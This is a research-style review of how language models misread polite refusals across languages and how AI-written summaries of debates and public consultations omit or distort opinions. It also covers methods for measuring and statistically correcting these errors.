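*Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023), which covers eight languages, reports that training on direct answers helps models interpret indirect ones in the same language. Training on direct comments from a consultation may also help. A consultation usually collects plenty of these, and organisers with the skills and enough text could use them to train a model.

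Context matters even when a model has learned the conventions. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the pictures so that each request came with the wrong scene, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 93% to 80% in English and from 88% to 81% in Korean. It still answered most questions correctly, presumably because the wording and the answer options provided strong clues. Since the test used wrong pictures rather than removing them, the drop doesn't show how well a model would do with no context at all.

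A comment on a planning website usually comes with much less context. The reader doesn't know how the writer gets on with the council, what she said at an earlier meeting or whether she was smiling. Winkler and colleagues had a separate label for answers that can't be classified without more context, such as "It's Guys' Night!" in reply to an offer of sangria, which could be an eager yes or a firm no, depending on what the friends usually drink. Only 24 of the 438 answers received this label, but every answer came with its question. If an organiser exports comments to a spreadsheet without the questions, many more answers will be impossible to classify.

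The right label for these comments is "unclear". Most tests don't offer that option, so a model that does well may have learned to choose a meaning when a careful person would ask the writer. To find out why a model misreads comments, an organiser could give it some comments alone, then with the question and the proposal, and then with a note on the relevant conventions. If the model understands the comments once it has the question and proposal, it lacked context, but if it also needs the note, it lacked knowledge of those conventions.

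### Refusals that look like agreement

None of the scores above measures how often models mistake polite disagreement with a proposal for agreement. Missing an indirect request is a different error, because a reader who misses a hint to open a window doesn't conclude that the speaker likes it closed.

*Ebisu* (2026) contains the closest match, a set of 94 question-and-answer exchanges in which the model has to identify implicit agreement and refusal in Japanese companies' answers. It scores models by accuracy, which counts a refusal read as agreement and an agreement read as refusal as equal errors. An organiser would need the two error rates separately, because the first error overstates support and the second understates it. The "indirect refusal" task in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) requires the model to complete a Japanese refusal, not to recognise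 one.

The clearest example of missed refusals comes from safety testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that a model judging chatbots' responses to harmful requests failed to detect refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of a response. In English, the chatbots often began with "I cannot", but in Farsi they tended to explain first, and some offered a legal alternative without stating a refusal. The judge often missed even explicit refusals in the middle of a response. People also put reasons or kind words before a refusal, as Takahashi and Beebe's participants did, so a similar judge might count their objections as support.

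Tests of mock politeness, in which courteous words carry an insult, offer some evidence on whether models can recognize a negative message behind courtesy. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) asked six models to classify 100 Chinese dialogues as sincerely polite, mock polite or rude. In one dialogue, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, and a friend says his presence is a huge mark of respect to the place.

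With simple instructions, the models sorted 72% to 86% of the dialogues correctly. The researchers examined the errors of one model, Kimi K2. Without definitions, it confused mock politeness with sincere politeness in 8% to 10% of cases. These percentages seem to be shares of all dialogues, so the error rate among the mock-polite ones would be higher.

Kang and colleagues built a larger test from a Chinese television drama about rival consorts at the imperial court. They took the correct answers mainly from 47 hours of commentary by one analyst, so an answer marked wrong may sometimes be a reasonable alternative reading. When sorting lines into the same three categories, GPT-6 Astra was right 89.6% of the time and GPT-5 was right 59.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right 73.2% of the time when choosing what a speaker really intended.

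Newer models are therefore much better at noticing insincere courtesy, but this may not help them recognize a polite refusal. The Japanese resident's courtesy is probably sincere, so a model could correctly classify her comment as genuinely polite and still count her as a supporter.

### The opposite risk: finding refusals that aren't there

An organiser worried about missed refusals might tell the model to look for them. The two Chinese studies tried something similar by adding a definition of mock politeness to the instructions, but their results conflict.

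In Zhang and colleagues' test, the definition raised the accuracy of ByteDance's Doubao model from 86% to 91% and reduced Kimi's confusion between mock and sincere politeness, but GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. In Kang and colleagues' test, the definition lowered the accuracy of all three models tested, by 4.6 points for Gemma-4-31B and by 11.5 and 15.8 points for two versions of Qwen3-8B. Their definition described politeness that hides an intent to attack or manipulate, which may have led the models to detect attacks where there were none.

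Overall accuracy can't confirm that explanation, but another of their results fits it. Kang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B on the analyst's interpretations and had it judge whether a speaker's feelings matched the words, partly differed from them or were the opposite. Of 71 lines where the feelings and words partly differed, the model labelled 42 as opposite. If a model made the same error when summarizing responses to a consultation, it might report a supporter with one reservation as an opponent.

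General explanations of implied meaning also have mixed effects. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports results for three small models given an outline of a linguistic theory before each question. Their scores on irony rose from 40–55% to 51–73%, but two of the three did worse on questions about deceit.

Models over-interpret even without such instructions. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested 12 models on English questions whose implied meaning depends on the situation. In one, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

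On 400 difficult questions, the models scored 45% to 67%, while people averaged 88%. The researchers picked many of these questions because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary conversation. But the models often chose meanings that people considered too strong for the context, which would be a serious fault in software that looks for hidden objections.

How much a model infers depends partly on its instructions. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compares instructions for the Japanese company answers. Under one version, the model must consider whether a polite phrase deflects the question. Under another, it must take the words literally and not infer a refusal from politeness, so *kento shite mairimasu*, "we will consider it", counts as a mild commitment. The same sentence could therefore count towards yes or no depending on the instructions,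 so readers need to see them to understand how a report reached its result.

The better choice also depends on how common hidden refusals are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments mean what they say and 100 contain a hidden objection. With GPT-4 Turbo's error rates from the Korean study, a model would misread 42 of the hidden objections and about 138 of the plain comments, or 180 in all. With Claude 3 Opus's rates, it would misread 25 of the hidden objections and about 277 of the plain comments, or roughly 300 in all. Those rates come from old models and don't concern refusals, but with any model, when most people write plainly, even a modest tendency to over-interpret can cause more errors than it prevents.

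The distribution of errors across language groups also matters. If nearly all the hidden objections come from one group, missing 42 of them could make that group look far more favourable than it is.

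## Comparisons of debates and consultations with their summaries

The comprehension tests presented one remark at a time. A summary of a debate or consultation has to condense hundreds of remarks, and a model that understood every one could still leave some out or credit them to the wrong side. Researchers have looked for such errors by comparing real debates and consultations with their summaries. Their methods are best at detecting omissions and much worse at detecting reversals and changes in stance strength, mainly because software does most of the scoring.

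### Why similarity scores miss reversed opinions

Automatic checks usually measure how similar a summary is to the original. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) uses an invented debate about office spending to show how badly this can fail. In the debate, John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

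They scored four summaries of this debate with two standard measures. ROUGE-2 counts how many pairs of neighbouring words the summary shares with the original. BERTScore uses a language model to match each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. For the last column, the researchers compared each person's words only with what the summary attributed to that person.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
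|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On the whole debate, both measures gave the summary with the swapped opinions a higher score than the fair paraphrase. The swapped version uses nearly the same words as the original, so attributing opinions to the wrong people lowers its score only slightly. A summary of the street consultation could likewise get a good score while saying that shopkeepers welcomed the closure and cyclists opposed it, when the opposite was true.

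Scoring each speaker separately gives the swapped summary a lower score than the paraphrase (0.50 against 0.56). But the paraphrase's score is still much closer to the swapped summary's than to the faithful one's, so a low score may mean that a summary reversed an opinion or only that it used different words. A change in strength would be even harder to detect, because a summary saying that John "supports" the proposal would lose only the word "strongly", which would probably lower the score very little.

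### Reconstructing each speech from the summary

Cunningham, Cross and Greene then applied the speaker-by-speaker method to the European Parliament. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, a period for which the Parliament published official English translations of its transcripts. Five models summarized the debates in English: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small models that anyone can download, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model used four methods to summarize both the original multilingual transcript and the official translation of every debate, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

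To score a summary, the researchers gave it to another model, Qwen3, with the name of one speaker. Qwen3 wrote down the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributed to that person. The researchers then used BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with the actual speech. If the summary never mentioned the speaker, Qwen3 had nothing to reconstruct, and the score was close to zero.

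The reconstructions seem reliable. Three experts judged 30 of them and found them accurate in 96% of their verdicts. When the researchers repeated the step with three other models, the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

BERTScore roughly separates omission from misrepresentation. Recall falls when the summary leaves out part of a speech, and precision falls when the summary attributes something to the speaker that the speech does not support. A reversed position should lower precision, but so would unusual wording, and the researchers did not count reversals. The study therefore provides good evidence about omission, weaker evidence about misrepresentation, and almost no evidence about stance strength.

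The method is also stricter than most consultations need. If a summary includes "several members warned about the cost" without naming them, Qwen3 can't attribute the warning to anyone, and all those members get low scores. Leaving out names is a loss in a parliament, because voters want to know what their representatives said, but a planning report can omit residents' names as long as it keeps their views.

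### Speeches in the middle of a debate

The order in which people spoke affected the scores more than the language they used. Models that summarized a whole debate in one step tended to underrepresent speeches in the middle, and Phi-4 and Gemma 3 omitted many of those speakers. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern.

The researchers had more success with hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes small parts first and then combines the summaries. The model summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal. In the two-level version, it then merged all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another, and so on, and wrote the final summary from these.

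The table shows the average scores implied by the study's regression coefficients for the first, middle and last speakers in a debate.

| Model | One step: first | Middle | Last | Two levels: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
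| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Even the faithful summary of the doughnut debate scored only 0.77, so these scores cannot be read as the percentage of a speech that a summary covers. But the differences within a row are large. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked in one step, the first speaker scored more than twice as high as the middle one. The two-level method narrowed that gap by including more from the middle speaker and less from the first. Equal treatment does not guarantee a good summary, however. With two levels, Gemma 3 treated all speakers about equally because it conveyed very little of what any of them said.

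The effect of order could become a language bias if an organiser groups comments by language. Suppose the French comments come first, then the Arabic, then the Portuguese. If the model tends to leave out material from the middle of a long text, the summary will underrepresent the Arabic speakers, even if the model processes Arabic perfectly. Shuffling the comments would spread the loss across the three languages.

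Hierarchical summarization includes more speakers, but it might also make them sound surer than they were. In the two-level version, each position goes through a model three times, and Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing could keep raising expressed certainty. The summarization study did not measure certainty, so whether this happened is unknown.

The summaries, especially those by the Claude models, also included more of what left-of-centre members said. The difference was mainly in recall, as the models left out more of the other parties' speeches rather than inventing positions for them. With Phi-4, the difference was measurable only in the hierarchical summaries, because the one-step summaries left out too many speakers from every party.

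### A penalty for less common languages

The researchers sorted the languages into four levels by number of Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had learned from. When the models summarized the multilingual transcript, speakers of languages with fewer articles scored lower, as the researchers had expected. These speakers also scored lower when the models summarized the official English translations, although the researchers had expected the penalty to disappear.

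The penalty was clearest in the Claude models. The researchers couldn't detect it in Phi-4 or Gemma 3 for speeches in the middle of a debate, because the scores for those speeches were already extremely low. Hierarchical summarization generally didn't remove the penalty.

One possible explanation is that the official translations had already lost something. The Parliament often translated through a third language, so a speech might go into a more common language before English. Such a loss would resemble the one Mohammad and his co-authors found in human translations of Arabic posts into English.

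The penalty may also come partly from the scoring. The researchers compared each English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, even when the summary came from the English translation. If the multilingual model needed for this comparison is worse at matching English with Estonian than with German, an Estonian speaker will score lower even when the summary is perfect. The penalty would then persist with official translations, as it did here.

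Scoring the official English translation of each speech against the original would be a useful check, but Cunningham, Cross and Greene don't report doing this. If Estonian translations already scored lower than German ones, the summarizing models would not have caused all of the gap. The researchers do acknowledge the limits of multilingual scoring and the small number of speeches in the rarer languages.

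This is still the most relevant evidence on how models treat several languages in one summary, because it follows the same speeches through translation and summarization. It gives a reason to check whether some language groups lose more than others, but it isn't strong enough to show how much more. It also doesn't include a count of who was for or against.

### Counting the arguments for and against

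A later study by the same researchers and Antonio Rago comes closer to such a tally. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compares how well supported each part of a proposal appears in a debate and in its summary. The researchers collected 511 arguments from three European Parliament debates held between 2006 and 2008, and report detailed results for two of the debates.

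In these debates, members discuss a text whose numbered paragraphs are called provisions. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare arguments and provisions in pairs and decide whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. From these decisions, they built one graph for the debate and another for each summary, with arguments linked to provisions or to other arguments. They then gave every provision a score between 0 and 1.

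A provision starts at 0.5. If *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the strengths of the arguments that directly support it, the formula first combines them into one number, *S*:

*S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …*

It combines the attacking arguments into *A* in the same way. The provision's score is then:

*score = 0.5 + (S − A) ÷ 2*

Scores above 0.5 mean that support outweighs opposition. In the study's main results, every argument starts with a strength of 0.2, which rises or falls if other arguments support or attack it.

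Suppose a provision has three supporters and three attackers, each with a strength of 0.2. Then *S* and *A* are both 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, and the score is 0.5. If the summary drops two of the attackers, *A* falls to 0.2 and the score rises to 0.5 + (0.488 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.644. The omission makes the provision look fairly popular, although nothing in the summary is false.

Cunningham and colleagues call this score the provision's "strength", but it doesn't measure stance strength. An argument starts at 0.2 whether the speaker calls the provision a catastrophe or has a small doubt about it, so a summary could soften every objection without changing the score. The method measures the combined effect of omissions and reversals on the balance between the two sides. It doesn't separate them, because the researchers left matching individual arguments between debate and summary to future work.

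### From a contested provision to a popular one

The table shows the scores of seven provisions from a debate about Europe's internal market and globalisation. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku wrote the summaries.

| Provision | Debate | Sonnet's summary | Haiku's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
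| 14 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Provision 15 was a request that the European Commission and the member states continue the Better Regulation programme. It received slightly more opposition than support in the debate, but Haiku's summary made approval seem nearly unanimous. The researchers found three arguments for the provision and one against in Haiku's summary, and five for and six against in Sonnet's.

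These lists support the claim that Haiku left out most of the opposition, but they also raise doubts about the scores. If each listed argument had a strength of 0.2, Haiku's summary would score 0.644 instead of 0.89, and Sonnet's would score 0.467 instead of 0.54. The differences presumably come from other arguments in the graph that strengthen or weaken the listed ones, which for Sonnet would be enough to turn slight opposition into slight support.

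Some of the links are also hard to defend. One of the three supporting arguments in Haiku's summary is that Europe must invest in education, research and innovation. One of the attacks in Sonnet's summary is a complaint that member states hesitate over long-term economic decisions. Neither has much to do with whether the Better Regulation programme should continue.

Such links are unsurprising because the task is difficult. Human coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments, and two coders gave a pair the same label 76.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the final human labels for 68% of pairs, and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched them for 74%.

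Only 19% to 53% of the provisions in the two debates stayed on the same side of 0.5 in a summary, a share the researchers call "balance-consistency". This measure ignores how far a score moves. If provision 11 scored exactly 0.50 in the debate, the move to 0.52 in Sonnet's summary counts as a failure. Provision 16 counts as a success because it stayed above 0.5, although Sonnet's summary raised it from 0.60 to 0.90.

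In the other debate, 52% of the provisions in Sonnet's summary stayed within 0.1 of their original score, but only 26% stayed on the same side of 0.5. At least a quarter of the provisions must therefore have failed the balance test without moving by more than 0.1. In Haiku's summary of the internal market debate, no provision stayed within 0.1 of its original score.

The usual similarity scores hardly distinguished these summaries. BERTScore ranged only from 0.82 to 0.84 across both models and both debates, so someone relying on it would have had no reason to prefer Sonnet's summary of the internal market debate to Haiku's.

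### How shortening alone changes the score

A more basic problem with the formula is that the score can change even when a summary keeps the two sides in proportion, because the summary contains fewer arguments than the debate. The table shows this effect when every argument has a strength of 0.2 and links directly to the provision. The pro-con ratio is the number of arguments for a provision divided by the total number for and against it.

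| Arguments for | Arguments against | Pro-con ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.615 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.548 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.506 |

In all three rows, supporters outnumber opponents two to one. But *S* and *A* can't exceed 1, and both approach it as the number of arguments grows, so the difference between them shrinks. A long debate with a clear majority can therefore score almost the same as an evenly divided one. If a summary cut 20 arguments for and 10 against down to 4 and 2, the score would rise from 0.548 to 0.615, as though the summary had favoured the supporters.

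Some of the provisions that scored close to 0.50 in the debate may therefore have been less contested than they appear, and part of the increase in the summaries may come from shortening alone. The researchers got similar results with starting strengths of 0.15 and 0.25, so the results do not depend on choosing exactly 0.2. However, the problem with shortening would occur at all three values.

The pro-con ratio avoids the problem, and the study reports its average across provisions. In the internal market debate, the average was 0.50 in the transcript, 0.52 in Sonnet's summary and 0.65 in Haiku's. In the other debate, it was 0.53, 0.52 and 0.58. On this measure, Sonnet kept the balance almost unchanged, while Haiku shifted it towards support in both debates. Opposite errors in different provisions can cancel out in an average, and the averages still depend on the doubtful links. But they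 are better evidence than provision 15's rise from 0.47 to 0.89 that Haiku's summaries favoured supporters.

Cunningham and colleagues don't say which language version of the transcripts they used. Everything they quote is in English, so they probably worked from the official translations. The study therefore shows how summarization can change the balance of a debate, but not whether summaries leave out more arguments from members who spoke less common languages.

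### The summary of Canada's AI consultation

Public consultations usually lack the named speakers and formal proposal of a parliamentary debate. In Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, for example, more than 11,000 people gave about 64,600 responses to 26 questions over 30 days in October 2025.

Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash helped sort the responses into themes. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the responsible ministry said human reviewers had made sure at least 90% of responses went into the right category, but it didn't explain how it had defined success. An opinion piece, BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, says the ministry also used output from these models in drafting its report.

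The report could get a perfect sorting score and still misrepresent people's opinions, because "AI in schools could perhaps help some children" and "Keep AI out of our schools" both belong under education.

The report also gave few figures. BetaKit notes that it says respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, but not who or how many did so. The phrase could mean that many people mentioned talent or that a few felt strongly about it, so a reader may mistake a frequently raised subject for a strongly held opinion.

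The government had also asked a task force of 28 experts for advice and received 32 reports, which it published. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares these reports with the official summary. Geist, a law professor, had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarize the reports and list the areas of disagreement. He concludes that the government consistently softened the experts' advice.

Geist reports that the experts repeatedly blamed Canada's weak position on its failure to turn excellent research into products and companies. The official summary instead presented every policy area as an equal priority. Some experts warned that the country relied too much on grants, which protected companies from competition without bringing them customers. They wanted the government to buy from those companies instead. Others partly blamed slow government decisions, a criticism that Geist says is missing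 from the official summary.

This is the only comparison in this group that directly addresses softening, but it is commentary rather than measurement. Geist asked his chatbots to look for disagreement, which probably made it more prominent in their summaries than in a summary written to describe common themes. Officials also had good reason to tone down criticism of the government, so the comparison can't show whether the softening came from the models or from the people who edited their output.

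### Comparing the official summary with random text

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined how well the official report covered the public's responses. He analysed 2,496 responses about education and skills and 2,757 about safety and public trust. The report's summary of each topic was six sentences long.

Software converted every response and every summary sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A response's coverage is its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary:

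*coverage = the highest similarity between the response and any one of the six sentences*

A summary that never mentions libraries should therefore give low coverage to someone who wrote only about libraries.

In the first version of the study, published in April 2026, Mahajan compared the official summaries with sets of six responses drawn at random, repeating the draw 2,000 times. Average coverage was 0.514 for the official education summary and 0.565 for the random sets. For safety and trust, it was 0.533 and 0.579. Mahajan concluded that both official summaries represented the public worse than a random selection of responses.

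The claim that Canada's summaries were worse than random text is out of date. In a later version, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length, and the official summaries had higher average coverage. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on which software converted the texts into numbers. The first baseline had probably favored the random selections, because each response could combine answers to as many as three questions and so contain much more than one sentence of the summary.

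The exclusion rates in the April version also need caution, because the threshold for exclusion rises with average coverage. Mahajan counted a response as excluded if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average, and found that 16.9% of the education responses and 15.3% of the trust responses were excluded. About 16% of the values in any bell-shaped distribution lie that far below the average, so a much better summary could raise everyone's coverage and still exclude about the same share.

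Mahajan grouped responses with similar content and calculated the share of each group that fell below the threshold.

| Topic | Group of responses | Below the threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 0.0 |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 34.5 |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 40.3 |
| Education | Criticism of educational technology | 78.6 |
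| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 88.1 |

The summaries were closest to responses that accepted the consultation's aims and furthest from those that questioned them. This finding remains in the later version, which reports that low coverage was concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight.

Low coverage may not mean that the summary left out respondents' views, because it may only have softened them. The April version also found that short responses and certain styles of writing tended to have lower coverage. Suppose someone wrote "Keep this garbage away from my kids," and the official summary said "Some respondents opposed the use of AI in classrooms." The summary includes the objection but removes its force, and the similarity may be low because the two sentences sound so different.

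A summary might also appear to cover a critic well even if it reported the opposite of her opinion, as in the doughnut debate. Low coverage is evidence that a summary left opinions out, but coverage can't be used to identify reversals or measure stance strength.

The later version also suggests that the ministry could have covered more opinions without writing a longer report. Mahajan built alternative summaries of the same length from text in the responses, using one set of responses to choose the text and others to test it. These summaries had higher average coverage and also improved coverage of the worst-covered responses. Part of the improvement may come from style, since members of the public naturally write like one another. Quoting their sentences also preserves their hedges and emphasis.

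Mahajan removed the French responses before the April analysis. The later version reports the same total of 5,253 responses, so it probably leaves them out too. This is a serious gap in a country with two official languages, because neither version can show whether the models that sorted the responses soften French criticism more than English criticism.

### Minority views in one language

DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of public opinion, uses people's judgments instead of similarity scores alone. It contains opinions from 3,000 participants in the United States and ratings of summaries by 4,500 people. In tests of 18 language models with this dataset, the summaries tended to under-represent minority views.

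This is evidence of omission, and it doesn't depend on how closely one text resembles another. But a person who strongly opposes a policy might give a low rating for representation because the summary leaves out her objection, reports it too mildly or buries it in a list of concerns. The ratings don't distinguish between these errors, and ratings from American participants can't show what happens to a view in translation.

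Average ratings can also hide the problem. Suppose 90 of 100 residents support closing the shopping street, 10 strongly oppose it, and the summary includes only the support. If the supporters rate the summary 5 out of 5 and the opponents rate it 1, the average is 4.6. In a multilingual city, those ten opponents might include nearly everyone who commented in Arabic, so an organiser would need to check each language group's ratings separately to notice the omission.

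## Measuring and correcting the error in the overall result

Checking each language group separately can show that a result misrepresents one of them, but a council also needs to know how far off the overall result is. For a tally, native speakers can read a sample of the original comments, and the organiser can use their findings to correct the totals. No formula can correct a written summary, so organisers have to prevent errors in it or find them by reading.

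### How identical groups come to look different

Suppose a city receives 100 comments in each of two languages, A and B, about closing the shopping street. The two groups have the same mix of views. The pipeline classifies every comment in language A correctly. In language B, it classifies ten mild opponents as mild supporters and ten strong opponents as mild ones. The table shows this constructed example on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for).

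| Position | True number in each group | As read in A | As read in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| −1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| +1 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| +2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The results show a gap of 0.3 between two groups that agree. The ten reversed opponents each moved two points, which accounts for 0.2 of the gap, and the ten softened opponents each moved one point, which accounts for the other 0.1. Language B still has 20 mild opponents because ten people left that row and ten others joined it.

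The combined tally changes too. Of the 200 people, 50% are against the closure and 40% are for it, but the pipeline reports 45% on each side, so the council would conclude that the city is evenly divided. Only the reversals affect this tally. If the pipeline's only mistake had been to soften the strong opponents' views, the shares for and against would be exactly right, and a report that gave only shares would not show the error.

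Adding participants would not remove this error. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the means is about 0.4, so a gap of 0.3 might be due to chance. With 10,000 people in each group and the same rates of misreading, the gap would still be 0.3, but the margin would shrink to about 0.04, making the false difference look real.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which have no consistent direction, from systematic ones. It cites poorer performance on certain linguistic styles as an example of a systematic error. Misreading polite refusals in one language is also systematic, and its effect on the overall result grows with the number of people who write that way.

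### Correcting the tally

Let *p* be the true share of supporters in a group and *q* the share that the pipeline reports. Let *f* be the rate at which the pipeline reads non-supporters (opponents and undecided people) as supporters, and *g* the rate at which it reads supporters as non-supporters. The reported supporters are the true supporters whom the pipeline reads correctly plus the non-supporters whom it misreads:

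*q = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p = (q − f) ÷ (1 − f − g)*

In language B, 60 people are not supporters and the pipeline misreads 10 of them, so *f* is 1/6. It misreads no supporters, so *g* is 0. The reported share of 50% becomes (0.5 − 1/6) ÷ (5/6) = 0.4, which is the true 40%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use the method to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

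To estimate *f*, native speakers need to check a random sample of all the comments in the language, whatever label each one received. If an organiser asked them to check only the 50 comments that the pipeline labelled as supportive, they would find ten mistakes and report an error rate of 20%. But *f* is the share of true non-supporters whom the pipeline misreads, which is 10 out of 60, or about 17%. Putting 20% into the formula would give 37.5% support instead of 40%.

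The formula also can't correct the mean, because *f* and *g* leave out the strong opponents whom the pipeline classified as mild. To correct the mean, the organiser needs to know how the pipeline classifies people at each of the five positions. In language B, it classifies two-thirds of strong opponents correctly, so the 20 it reports must come from 30. The other ten were reported as mild opponents and make up half of the 20 in that group. The remaining ten in the group are true mild opponents. The pipeline classifies half of all mild opponents correctly, so there must be 20 of them. The other ten were reported as mild supporters, which leaves 20 true mild supporters among the 30 reported. Estimating how the pipeline classifies people at five positions takes far more coded comments than estimating two error rates.

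Even a perfect correction fixes only the totals. It doesn't identify the ten residents whom the pipeline wrongly counted as supporters, or change a sentence saying that they welcomed the plan.

### Why each language needs its own error rates

An organiser may want to save money on native-speaker coding by estimating one pair of error rates and using it for every language. In the example, the pipeline misclassifies 10 of the 120 non-supporters in the two groups combined, so the shared *f* is 1/12.

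| | Language A (%) | Language B (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reported support | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Corrected with a shared *f* | 34.5 | 45.5 | 40 |
| Corrected with separate rates | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The shared rate gets the overall share right but widens the false gap between the groups from 10 points to almost 11. It subtracts too much from language A, where the pipeline made no mistakes, and too little from language B.

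Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two language models instead of two languages. A third model judged whether their answers to exam questions were right. On biology questions, its error rates differed so much between the two models that correcting both results with the same rates could make the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. In simulations, a large enough difference in error rates made this shared correction worse than no correction. A pipeline that reads French more accurately than Turkish would create the same conditions.

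Different models also make different errors (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026), so the size and direction of the bias in a result can change with the choice of model. If a supplier updates the model during a consultation, the organiser needs to estimate *f* and *g* again.

### How sampling error carries over

An organiser who has read only a sample of the comments doesn't know *f* and *g* exactly, and any error in them passes into the corrected share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. In the notation used here, it is:

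*variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/a + p² × g(1 − g)/b] ÷ (1 − f − g)²*

Here *n* is the number of comments the pipeline read, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of non-supporters and supporters in the sample that people coded. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the other two stay the same until people code more comments.

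Suppose language B has 10,000 comments instead of 100, with the same views and misreadings. The table compares four ways of estimating support.

| Method | Estimated support (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pipeline | 50 | ±1.0 |
| Correct the pipeline with 100 coded comments | 40 | ±6.9 |
| Correct the pipeline with 400 coded comments | 40 | ±3.6 |
| Ignore the pipeline and report the 100 coded comments | 40 | ±9.6 |

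Only the method with the smallest margin of error gives the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 machine-judged items and 200 that people had also labelled. The usual interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

Correcting the pipeline isn't always better than ignoring it. If the pipeline in this example also misread one supporter in ten, the margin with 100 coded comments would rise from 6.9 to 9.3 points, hardly better than the 9.6 points from reporting the coded comments alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges of which chatbot answer people preferred, and none was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. On an easier set of comparisons, even a fairly small model was accurate enough. So where the pipeline reads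 a language poorly, an organiser may do just as well by publishing what native speakers found in a random sample. If there are only 40 comments in Turkish, someone who reads Turkish can read them all.

Very small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case where one error rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. A sample without errors can also be misleading. If native speakers check comments from 40 supporters and find that the pipeline read them all correctly, *g* could still be as high as 7%, since that rate would produce no errors in 40 comments about one time in twenty. Lee and colleagues allow for this by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct reading to each count.

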